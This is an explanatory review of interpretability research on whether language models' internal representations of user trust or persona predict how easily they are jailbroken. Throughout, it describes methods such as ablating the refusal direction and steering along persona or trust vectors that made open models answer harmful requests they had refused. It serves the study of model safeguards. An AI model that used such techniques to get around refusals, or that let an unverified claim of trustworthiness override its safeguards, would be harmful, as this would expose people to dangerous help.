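# Whether a language model's internal representations of trust or persona predict how easily it is jailbroken

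## The question and the tools used to study it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn language models into chat assistants by training them further to follow instructions and refuse requests for dangerous or abusive help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give help it would normally refuse.

As a language model reads a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that correspond to who seems to be speaking and to the character the model is playing. These patterns might predict how easily the model can be jailbroken, since it might be more vulnerable when it treats its user as trustworthy or has slipped into some role. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts),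 because anyone can download such a model and examine its internal computations.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and attack success rate

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful prompts paired with safe refusals (Labunets, 2026, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*). Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models with a public recipe of this kind. The recipe includes the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written answers. It then uses direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable. This training gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a list of banned topics, so the model may not refuse a harmful input that is unlike the training examples.

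Jailbreaks come in families. Some wrap the request in role-play or fiction, some append a string of text that an algorithm has optimised, and some use a second language model to rewrite the request until it gets through. The standard measure of all of them is the attack success rate (ASR), which belongs to a model *m* and an attack *a* together:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(m,a)=\frac{\text{harmful requests that } m \text{ answers under } a}{\text{harmful requests tried}}$$

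How often a model answers harmful requests depends heavily on both the model and the attack. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports this rate for requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama-2 7B answered 0.0% of them with no attack, 7.5% when an attacker model rewrote the request, and 34.5% when an algorithm optimised a string for each request. Qwen 7B answered 7.0%, 58.0% and 79.5% under the same conditions.

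Another language model usually judges whether a response counts as answering, and its mistakes affect the ASR. Studies also differ in what they count as answering. Arditi and colleagues scored refusal by looking for stock phrases and used a classifier to score harmful content separately, since a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless. Chang and colleagues drew 20 responses to every prompt and recorded the share that were not refusals, which gives each prompt a rate instead of a single pass or fail.

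### Activations and directions

Inside the model, every token has a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of attention, which draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on one token at a time. For a token's vector *x* at the start of layer *l*,

$$\tilde{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}, \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^{(l)})$$

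Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. Researchers must choose where to read them. Arditi and colleagues used the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, where the model has processed the whole request but not yet written anything.

A direction is a vector in this space that stands for a concept. The simplest recipe for one takes two sets of prompts, averages the activations in each, and subtracts:

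$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = r/\lVert r\rVert$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The projection of an activation *x* is the dot product $\hat{r}\cdot x$, which measures how far *x* lies along the direction.

In a toy model, each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5). Two harmless prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is *r* = (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful prompts project to 7.2 and 6.8, and the harmless ones to 2.2 and 1.8. If a harmful request inside a role-play gives (5, 2), its projection is 4.6, about halfway between the groups.

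Some studies instead score prompts by cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of *x*. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses cosine similarity for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two scores can rank prompts differently. In the toy model, the role-play prompt has a larger projection than the harmless prompt at (1, 2) but a smaller cosine (0.85 versus 0.98).

The other common source of directions is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. A logistic probe computes

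$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

and training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is near 1 for examples with the property and near 0 for the rest. The weight vector *w* then serves as the direction. A probe picks up anything that separates its training examples, wording and topic included. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ten prompts for each kind. Accuracy averaged 90% on held-out prompts from the same collections and 65% on prompts from other datasets.

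Researchers often evaluate a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Steering, ablation and the refusal direction

Reading leaves the model alone. Steering changes it while it runs, by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, and ablation removes whatever component lies along the direction:

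$$\text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha\,\hat{r} \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

In the toy model, steering the harmless activation (1, 2) with α = 5 moves it to (4, 6), the same activation as a harmful prompt. Ablating the steering direction from (4, 6) gives (−0.32, 0.24), whose projection onto that direction is 0.

Arditi and colleagues applied these operations to refusal in 2024, and most later work starts from their result. They studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed the difference of means at every layer and candidate token, and kept the vector that performed best on separate validation prompts. Ablating that vector made the models answer most harmful requests they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example,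 Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The vector became known as the refusal direction, although Arditi and colleagues concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. Later work found that refusal has more than one dimension. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) identifies cones of directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct directions across 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons.

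Refusal depends so heavily on a single direction partly because of how refusals begin. In OLMo-2-1B, Labunets traced the direction to the training signal on the first token of the refusal. If every refusal in the training data opens with the same word, the updates all pull the activations towards the same place. Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions along which a set of vectors spreads. For the first-token targets, it equals the number of examples divided by the count of the most common opening. A hundred refusals with the same opening give a stable rank of 1, and a hundred split evenly over ten openings give 10. When the openings were more varied, ablating a single direction removed refusal less completely.

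### Three versions of the question

"Does the signal predict jailbreaks?" can mean three different things, and evidence for one reading often gets quoted in support of another.

In the **prompt version** of the question, the model stays fixed, the prompts vary, and the question is whether successful attempts have different projections from failed ones. Arditi and colleagues found suggestive evidence in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refuses and appended an optimised string that defeats refusal. The cosine similarity with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts, while a random string of the same length left it high. But they tested one small model with one string, which was chosen because it worked. A forecast would have to distinguish successes from failures among attempts that weren't selected by outcome.

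In the **context version**, the model and the attack stay fixed while the context before the attack varies, such as a role, a persona or a set of standing instructions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, add a third variable and write ASR(*m*, *a*, *s*), where *s* is the state the context puts the model in. Under one attack, an ordinary personality description in the system prompt (the instructions at the head of a conversation) raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. Under another, a description of the same kind cut the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. No state produced a success without an attack.

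Park and colleagues then ran 50 jailbreak prompts on Llama-2-13B in six states, the default and five personalities. They trained a probe on the activation at the last token before the reply to separate successful jailbreaks from failures. The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.97, and each state's mean projection onto the probe's axis correlated with its attack success rate at *r* = 0.94, though this correlation is based on only six points. On role prompts that users had shared online, which the probe had not seen, the AUROC fell to 0.89 and the correlation to 0.61. The results show that activations before the reply hold information about whether a jailbreak will succeed in a given context. Because the probe was trained on jailbreak outcomes, they leave open whether a direction for trust or persona found without those outcomes would hold the same information. Park and colleagues do not claim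 that their axis plays a causal role.

The **model version** of the question is whether a model with more of some signal is easier to jailbreak than other models. Raw projections cannot be compared across models, because every model has its own coordinates. Chang and colleagues compared refusal directions from models that had the same data and safety training but came from different pretraining runs (pretraining is the long first phase of training, on general text). The directions were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.019 and 0.032. Scale also varies widely. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports an average variance per dimension, within one class of text, of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a projection of 5 means something different in each. A fair comparison needs a score in each model's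 own units, such as the gap between two kinds of user divided by the spread within one kind.

Models also differ in how often jailbreaks succeed and in which ones succeed. Chang and colleagues measured the two separately in their 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. Success rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, at 0.811 between different runs on the same data, and at 0.779 between models with different data. So which jailbreaks worked depended largely on the particular run. The overall success rate depended more on the data, which accounted for 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the run. A signal could therefore predict a model's average ASR well without predicting which attacks succeed.

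A signal can predict which prompts will jailbreak a model without predicting which models are easier to jailbreak. Suppose that in model A successful jailbreaks project to 3 on the refusal direction and refused attempts to 6, while in model B the figures are 13 and 16. The projection perfectly separates successful from refused attempts in both models. Model B has higher scores throughout, but it may still be easier to jailbreak.

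### Prediction and control

A second distinction, between prediction and control, applies to all three versions. A signal predicts jailbreaks if its natural variation on unaltered prompts correlates with whether a jailbreak succeeds, and it controls the model's behavior if artificially raising or lowering it changes what the model does. The experiments do not support treating control as a stronger form of prediction.

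It is well documented that a probe can predict a behaviour without providing a way to control it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a probe for cautious versus bold behaviour that accounted for almost 80% of the variation in its labels on held-out examples (R² = 0.795), but steering the model along the probe's direction did not produce the behaviour. A probe for eagerness to use tools, from the same layer and with nearly the same accuracy, did yield a working steering vector, so a weak probe or a badly chosen layer cannot explain the failure.

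The toy model shows how the direction that best separates prompts may not be the one that best steers behaviour. Within each group the points scatter along the line from upper left to lower right. A probe that discounts this scatter would choose the direction (0.71, 0.71), because both harmful prompts then score 7.1 and both harmless ones 2.1, a cleaner split than the difference of means gives. But a push along this direction won't necessarily change behaviour more. Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B by moving gradually between the two kinds of direction while holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, those probes steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment the two steered about equally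 well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the same direction can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. So if steering with a persona direction has little effect, that is poor evidence that the direction fails to predict jailbreaks.

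The opposite error is more common in writing about jailbreaks. Someone steers a model, sees refusals drop, and describes the signal as a predictor of vulnerability. One problem is that interventions can push activations to values that no prompt produces. In the toy model, ablation sets the projection to 0, while harmless prompts have projections near 2. A forced shift of that size can stop the model from refusing even if the signal barely varies between ordinary prompts, or varies in a way unrelated to which ones succeed as jailbreaks.

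Chang and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in twelve of their models, using the best layer and token for each. The share of plainly harmful requests that the models answered rose from between 22 and 30% to between 80 and 98%. Yet those with different pretraining runs were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks. Ablation worked on all twelve models, so its success alone cannot distinguish between them.

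*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits with no obvious link to safety also changed their attack success rate (ASR). The change correlated with how much the trait directions overlapped with the refusal direction. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with questionnaires after ablating the refusal direction. The altered models' answers attributed more consciousness and agency to themselves and more of a mind to robots and oceans, and expressed more belief in God. If a persona score changes when refusal is ablated, that shows the intervention affects both, but not that the score would have predicted refusal.

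## What is measured when a model is said to represent trust

Researchers use the word "trust" for at least three things a language model might represent. One is the concept of trust, as when a model reads a story in which Katherine trusts Alice. Another is the trustworthiness of a text, such as whether a product review seems sincere. A third is the model's own trust in its user, meaning how far it relies on the user's claims.

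Trust in the user has the clearest link to safeguards, because developers want models to treat some users differently from others. Under the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, Claude should extend different amounts of trust to different parties and should not assist someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others. Claude may therefore need to refuse one user a request that it should answer for another. If a model makes this decision using an internal estimate of how trustworthy the user is, an attacker might jailbreak it by posing as a nurse or a security researcher to raise that estimate.

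How trustworthy a model judges a text to be could indirectly affect how easily it is jailbroken, when the text is the user's message or a web page the model is reading. The concept of trust is less closely related to jailbreaking. A model needs that concept to follow a novel about betrayal, but it could understand trust fully and still treat every user alike.

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) defines trust in the user as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, a definition borrowed from organisational psychology. An assistant is vulnerable in this sense when it acts on a claim it cannot check. Trust is therefore distinct from perceived trustworthiness, which depends on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. An assistant can also distrust a user without refusing to help. If a user says they have backed up their files and asks how to wipe a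 disk, the assistant can take their word for it, or it can give the same instructions but start with how to check the backup. Both replies help, but only the first relies on the claim. Steering six open models along directions learned from pairs of replies like these also changed how readily they carried out harmful tasks.

Ability and benevolence can have opposite effects on how safe it is to help a user. A skilled chemist with bad intentions is more dangerous to help than a clumsy one with the same intentions. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, studied models' outputs and found that the models treat competence, benevolence and integrity as more independent than people do. People tend to merge the three into an overall impression of a good person. A single trust score for a user may therefore hide the component of trust that matters for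 a harmful request.

### The concept of trust in GPT-J

*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, represents trust, and which human theory of trust that representation most resembles. For each concept, the researchers had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories that show it and 100 that show its opposite, all about two software engineers named Katherine and Alice. They ran the stories through GPT-J, took the difference between its mean activations for the two sets at each of its 28 layers, and averaged these differences into a single direction. Every concept has two versions, because Katherine trusting Alice is different from Alice trusting Katherine.

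Debnath and colleagues first set a threshold for high similarity. They took both versions of 30 general concepts, such as happiness, jealousy, fear and cooperation, which gave 60 directions. About a fifth of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.6, which they used as the threshold. They then compared the direction for "Katherine trusts Alice" with those for 20 concepts from five theories of trust.

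| Theory | What trust involves | Average cosine with trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | Beliefs that the other is competent, willing and predictable | 0.730 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | An estimated probability that the other will act well | 0.697 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | Judged reliability together with emotional bonds | 0.670 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | First impressions, general disposition and institutional assurances | 0.664 | 5 of 6 |
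| Mayer | Willingness to be vulnerable | 0.453 | 5 of 9 |

The concepts closest to trust were confidence (0.92), experience (0.90) and reputation (0.90), while dependency (0.18) and expectation (0.22) were much further away. Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's representation of trust fits Castelfranchi's theory best, because that theory has both the highest average and the most concepts above the threshold. But its lead is small, and counting concepts favours theories that list more of them. McKnight's theory has the largest share of its concepts above the threshold.

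Mayer's theory ranks last because of two concepts, benevolence (−0.14) and risk (−0.85). Without them its average would be 0.72, almost equal to Castelfranchi's. The figure for risk is odd, because in Mayer's theory trusting someone means being willing to take a risk. The prompts followed this definition, contrasting stories in which Katherine is willing to take a risk to help Alice with stories in which she is not. Yet the resulting risk direction is almost opposite to the trust direction. Debnath and colleagues suggest that GPT-J associates risk with a meaning that trust does not require.

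The measured similarity between trust and other traits may depend as much on the choice of stories as on the model. The stories for willingness and for benevolence both show Alice helping Katherine, but willingness has a cosine of 0.89 with trust and benevolence has −0.14. The prompts differ mainly in the opposite stories, where an unwilling Alice doesn't help and a spiteful Alice deliberately causes trouble.

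In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël built directions for whether a prompt looks like a test of the model, in ten models of up to 7 billion parameters. Two directions built from different tasks with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When only the wording that framed the prompts changed, the cosine fell to 0.37. Debnath and colleagues used one wording per concept, so their cosines reflect both GPT-J's concepts and the phrasing of the prompts.

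The threshold doesn't solve this problem because confidence, reputation and competence are all desirable in a colleague, so their directions may share a component that separates pleasant stories from unpleasant ones.

GPT-J also had no safety training, so it never learned to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak therefore has nothing to get around, and the study cannot test whether trust predicts jailbreaks.

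### The trustworthiness of a review

Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, used chat models that do have such training, but asked them about texts. The texts were 1,400 first-person accounts of buying and using products, which readers had rated for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Ratings of 3 or more counted as high. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct each read every account. The prompt described the model as an evaluator of trustworthiness and asked for a one-word answer, "high" or "low". The researchers recorded activations at the last token, just before the model answered, so the results don't show that models track trustworthiness without being asked to.

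Yeo and colleagues measured attention heads, the units that run in parallel in each layer's attention step. For each head, they compared the average size of its output on high-trust and low-trust accounts. The differences were concentrated in the final layers of Qwen and the middle and later layers of Mistral, but appeared from early to late layers in Llama. A head with a large difference responds to something that varies between the two groups, but this could be anger or writing style as easily as sincerity.

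They then trained a logistic probe on every attention head, using 80% of the accounts for training and 20% for testing. The best probe was 66.5% accurate in Llama, 61.8% in Qwen and 66.9% in Mistral. Small neural networks trained as probes did about as well.

The paper does not give a baseline for these accuracies. Its scores for the separate classes imply that about 55% of the test accounts were rated high, so always answering "high" would be right about 55% of the time. Each reported figure is also the best result from many heads, 1,024 each in Llama and Mistral and 784 in Qwen. With 280 test accounts, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the best of a thousand independent guessing probes would reach about 60%. Real heads are not independent, which lowers that figure somewhat, but Qwen's result is still not far above what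 chance could produce. Llama and Mistral show a modest signal.

Yeo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each property and compared the best F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. Fairness, certainty and the author's own accountability scored well, as did joy, while disgust and difficulty scored poorly. The paper reports that trust is most strongly associated with fairness, certainty and accountability, but the scores show only how easily each property can be read from the same activations. They don't measure its association with trust, or whether the direction for fairness resembles the direction for trust. F1 also depends on how common a property is. If 80% of accounts had it, a probe that always answered "yes" would score 0.89.

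Neither study measured a model's trust in the person it was talking to. Katherine and Alice are characters, and the reviewers wrote texts that were pasted into a prompt. Neither study recorded refusals, tried a jailbreak, or altered the trust signal to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

Even a strong probe for trust would leave open whether the model uses the information. A probe can look along any direction it likes, but the later layers of the model respond only to certain directions. Suppose the decision to refuse depends only on the projection $u\cdot x$, and trust lies along a direction *t* at right angles to *u*. Then adding any amount of trust changes nothing:

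$$u\cdot(x+\alpha t)=u\cdot x+\alpha\,(u\cdot t)=u\cdot x$$

A probe looking along *t* would still read the level of trust perfectly.

Probes can detect information in real networks that doesn't help with the task the network was trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still identify tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the network's pretrained word vectors. When the network started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61%. A chat model could similarly learn a representation of trust from the human writing in its pretraining, whether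 or not its safety training uses it.

Removing information gives a more direct test of whether a model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT this way, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained a probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new probe could beat guessing the most common answer. Probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, but deleting this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much the model depended on the property.

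More recent models show the same gap. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting sets of features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for sets of the same size that ranked high only for the probe. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 throughout, but pushing activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training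 point.

A signal that the model does not use could still predict jailbreaks. If attackers who sound trustworthy also tend to disguise the harmful part of a request, a trust score would correlate with jailbreak success even if no later layer used the signal. But the score would stop predicting success once attackers changed their style.

### What a control task shows

A probe can also score well because it has learned the labels for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. Such tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. The useful number is the gap between the two accuracies:

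$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the second probe could learn almost any labelling, its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

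A control task with random labels catches only some errors. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to such a task is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor substitute for a real language task. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect test questions in a model's training data, adds the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts as a second control.

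The review study would need both controls, but Yeo and colleagues report neither. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search would show how well the best of a thousand heads can do by luck. It would not test for memorisation, since each account appears only once and memorised labels are no help on new accounts. A classifier given only length, punctuation and emotional words would show how much of the 66% comes from style.

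The GPT-J study trained no classifier, so it needs a different check. Noël scored directions built to carry no information about test awareness, and they reproduced a substantial part of the published scores for it. For GPT-J, one could build a direction from pleasant and unpleasant office stories that have nothing to do with trust. If its cosine similarity with the trust direction were also near 0.9, the high figures for confidence and reputation would be little evidence of a specific link to trust.

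Probes for what a model believes about its user can fail in a similar way. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on prompts that open with an explicit cue about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes had an average F1 of 0.99 on prompts of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations reached 0.70 on those conversations. A trust vector built from prompts in which users say they are trustworthy could have the same weakness.

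## How the model's picture of the speaker affects refusal

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the first full test of how changing a model's picture of its user affects its refusals, mostly on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They changed the model's estimate of the user's attributes, which they call the user persona, either by describing the user in the prompt or by steering the activations. Steering towards a well-meaning user made the model answer more harmful requests, but most descriptions of a well-meaning user did not.

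### User personas in Llama 2 13B

The researchers chose four pro-social personas (curious, altruistic, law-abiding and power-avoidant) and their opposites (close-minded, selfish, unlawful and power-seeking). The control persona was someone who prefers coffee to tea. A second language model wrote about 100 first-person statements for each persona, such as "I value intellectual integrity" for the curious user.

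In the prompting condition, these statements came before the harmful request. For steering, the researchers turned each statement into a yes-or-no question and recorded Llama's activations with each answer filled in. They averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers to get a persona vector for each layer. Adding the selfish vector should make the model represent the user as more selfish, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

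The requests came from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama refused the originals, so another model rewrote them to look less blatant, and the researchers kept 100 of the new versions for evaluation. About a tenth of the rewrites were harmless and served as a second control. With no persona, Llama responded to 39% of the requests.

An automatic rater counted a response if the model began to answer or showed willingness to, so the 39% includes replies that would not have helped anyone do harm. The labels are also noisy. Human raters agreed only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.415, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and including the automatic rater lowered this to 0.378. With 100 requests and labels of this quality, a change of three or four percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference.

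Describing the user mostly made Llama more cautious. Most of the anti-social descriptions reduced responses, and "curious" was the only pro-social one that raised them significantly. Steering both raised and lowered the response rate. Subtracting the selfish vector had the largest effect, raising the rate from 39% to 52%. Adding the altruistic vector had a smaller effect, although it should amount to much the same thing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that models may represent a quality and the absence of its opposite differently, even when the two mean the same thing.

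Steering changed how Llama handled harmful requests but had little effect on the harmless rewrites, which helps rule out a general change in talkativeness. The written descriptions tended to increase refusals of both kinds of request, whether they described a good person or a bad one.

Steering worked best at layer 13 of 40. The researchers propose that by this layer the model has processed most of the input's meaning but has not yet begun selecting its next word. They tried every second layer from 5 to 39 and picked the one with the highest response rates, so the figures for layer 13 probably overstate the effect slightly. A separate experiment suggests that much of the safeguarding happens later. When the researchers read the model's output directly from individual layers after the 13th, the best single layer gave responses to 40% of the requests, but at least one of those layers gave a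 response to 55%. Different layers seem to block different requests, and a change to the user persona at layer 13 comes before most of those layers.

### More charitable readings of a request

Ghandeharioun and colleagues then asked why the model would answer more often when it pictured a kinder user. They used Patchscopes, a technique that copies activations from one prompt into another, where the model describes them in words. They steered Llama while it read a harmful request, copied the resulting activations, and had the model explain the motive behind the request.

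Subtracting the selfish vector made Llama's explanations of requests generous. It explained a request for misinformation about a current event as a "fictional study" meant to encourage critical thinking, and attributed a request about imitating well-known brands to a wish to avoid plagiarism. It described bad intentions more often when the vector was added.

To measure this, the researchers had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word:

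$$\Delta=\left(\frac{p_{\text{good}}-p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}}+p_{\text{bad}}}\right)_{\text{steered}}-\left(\frac{p_{\text{good}}-p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}}+p_{\text{bad}}}\right)_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The value in each bracket ranges from −1, when only "bad" is likely, to 1, when only "good" is likely. Subtracting the selfish vector gave higher values than adding it.

This fits the idea that the model answers because it interprets the request more charitably, but the copied activations still contain the steering vector, so the model may be describing the vector rather than a new interpretation of the request. One version of the test had no request, only the words "They are likely to". With the selfish vector subtracted, the model still produced text about asking permission and keeping information confidential, so the vector evidently encodes some notion of good intentions. A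 further experiment would be needed to show whether that notion changes how the model interprets a particular request, and whether that change causes it to answer.

### Whether geometry predicts the effect

The paper also claims that a persona vector's geometry predicts its effect on refusal. The vectors that most increased responses when subtracted tended to be close to the refusal vector. Cosine similarity to the refusal vector was 0.88 for selfish, 0.76 for power-seeking and 0.74 for unlawful, compared with a mean of 0.59 for all the personas. This refusal vector came from yes-or-no questions about refusing, so it differs from the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which separates harmful from harmless prompts.

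Subtracting the selfish vector raised the response rate by 13 percentage points, more than four times as much as subtracting the refusal vector, which raised it by 3 points, from 39% to 42%. This suggests that closeness to the refusal vector doesn't explain the effect, because if it did, subtracting the refusal vector itself should have worked best.

The lengths of the vectors might explain some of this gap, since subtracting a longer vector can move an activation further along the refusal vector despite a lower cosine. If responses rose in proportion to this movement, the selfish vector would have to be about five times as long as the refusal vector to explain the whole gap. The rest of the selfish vector might also matter, since even with a cosine of 0.88, the part at right angles to refusal is 47% as long as the whole vector.

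The format of the questions also inflates the cosines. Each of these vectors points from "no" towards "yes", and Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that vectors ending in "yes" were similar whatever their subject. Even the vectors for refusing and fulfilling requests, which have opposite meanings, were very similar in the early layers. A cosine of 0.59 is therefore roughly what any persona might show, and the 0.88 for selfish is about 1.3 standard deviations above it. When the researchers compared only vectors with the same answer format, personas that encouraged refusal separated from those that discouraged it, starting in the middle layers. The geometry therefore carries some information about the direction of a persona's effect on refusal, but it is a poor guide to the size of that effect.

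A clearer counterexample comes from work on the model's own character. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 97% to 2% using a direction whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18.

### Separating trust from compliance

Trust differs somewhat from each of these personas and is harder to isolate. A model tends to help users it treats as trustworthy and refuse others, so a probe trained on such conversations to detect trust may only learn to predict refusals.

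In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher tried to separate how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct represents a user's trustworthiness from whether it refuses, and repeated some of the tests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researcher had a larger model write conversations between an assistant and either a trustworthy or a manipulative user. Some users wanted confidential information, such as medical records, and others wanted knowledge of a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The dataset had two versions of 1,200 conversations each. In one, the assistant helped the trustworthy users and refused the manipulative ones. In the other, it refused everybody but acknowledged that the trustworthy users seemed trustworthy.

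The researcher trained logistic probes on each version and used the probe weights as trust vectors, then ablated the refusal direction from these vectors to get a second pair.

Steering with each of the four trust vectors made the 3B model respond to almost all of 200 harmful requests that were not used to build the refusal direction, slightly more than steering against the refusal direction did. Removing the refusal component from the trust vectors made little difference, which shows that the steering did not depend on adding that component directly, though it may still change refusal in later layers.

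Steering against refusal mostly produced straightforward answers to the harmful request, while steering towards trust more often produced answers that presented the restricted information as serving an educational or professional purpose, or that switched to a safe related topic. Replies that switch topic are not counted as refusals but reveal nothing restricted, so a low refusal rate overstates how far the safeguards have failed.

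Two further tests suggest that subtracting the trust vector does not simply make a model distrustful. In the first, the researcher used 100 harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. Steering towards refusal made the models refuse many of them, but subtracting the trust vector left refusals close to the normal level, especially in the 8B model. Refusals should have risen if lower trust led to more of them. In the second, the 3B model judged 90 short self-descriptions, 30 each from trustworthy people, untrustworthy people and people who mentioned only traits like being tall or left-handed. With the trust vector added, the model called even openly deceptive people trustworthy. With it subtracted, the model avoided giving a verdict rather than calling them untrustworthy. The researcher concedes that the vector may make the model see everything more favourably, whoever the user is.

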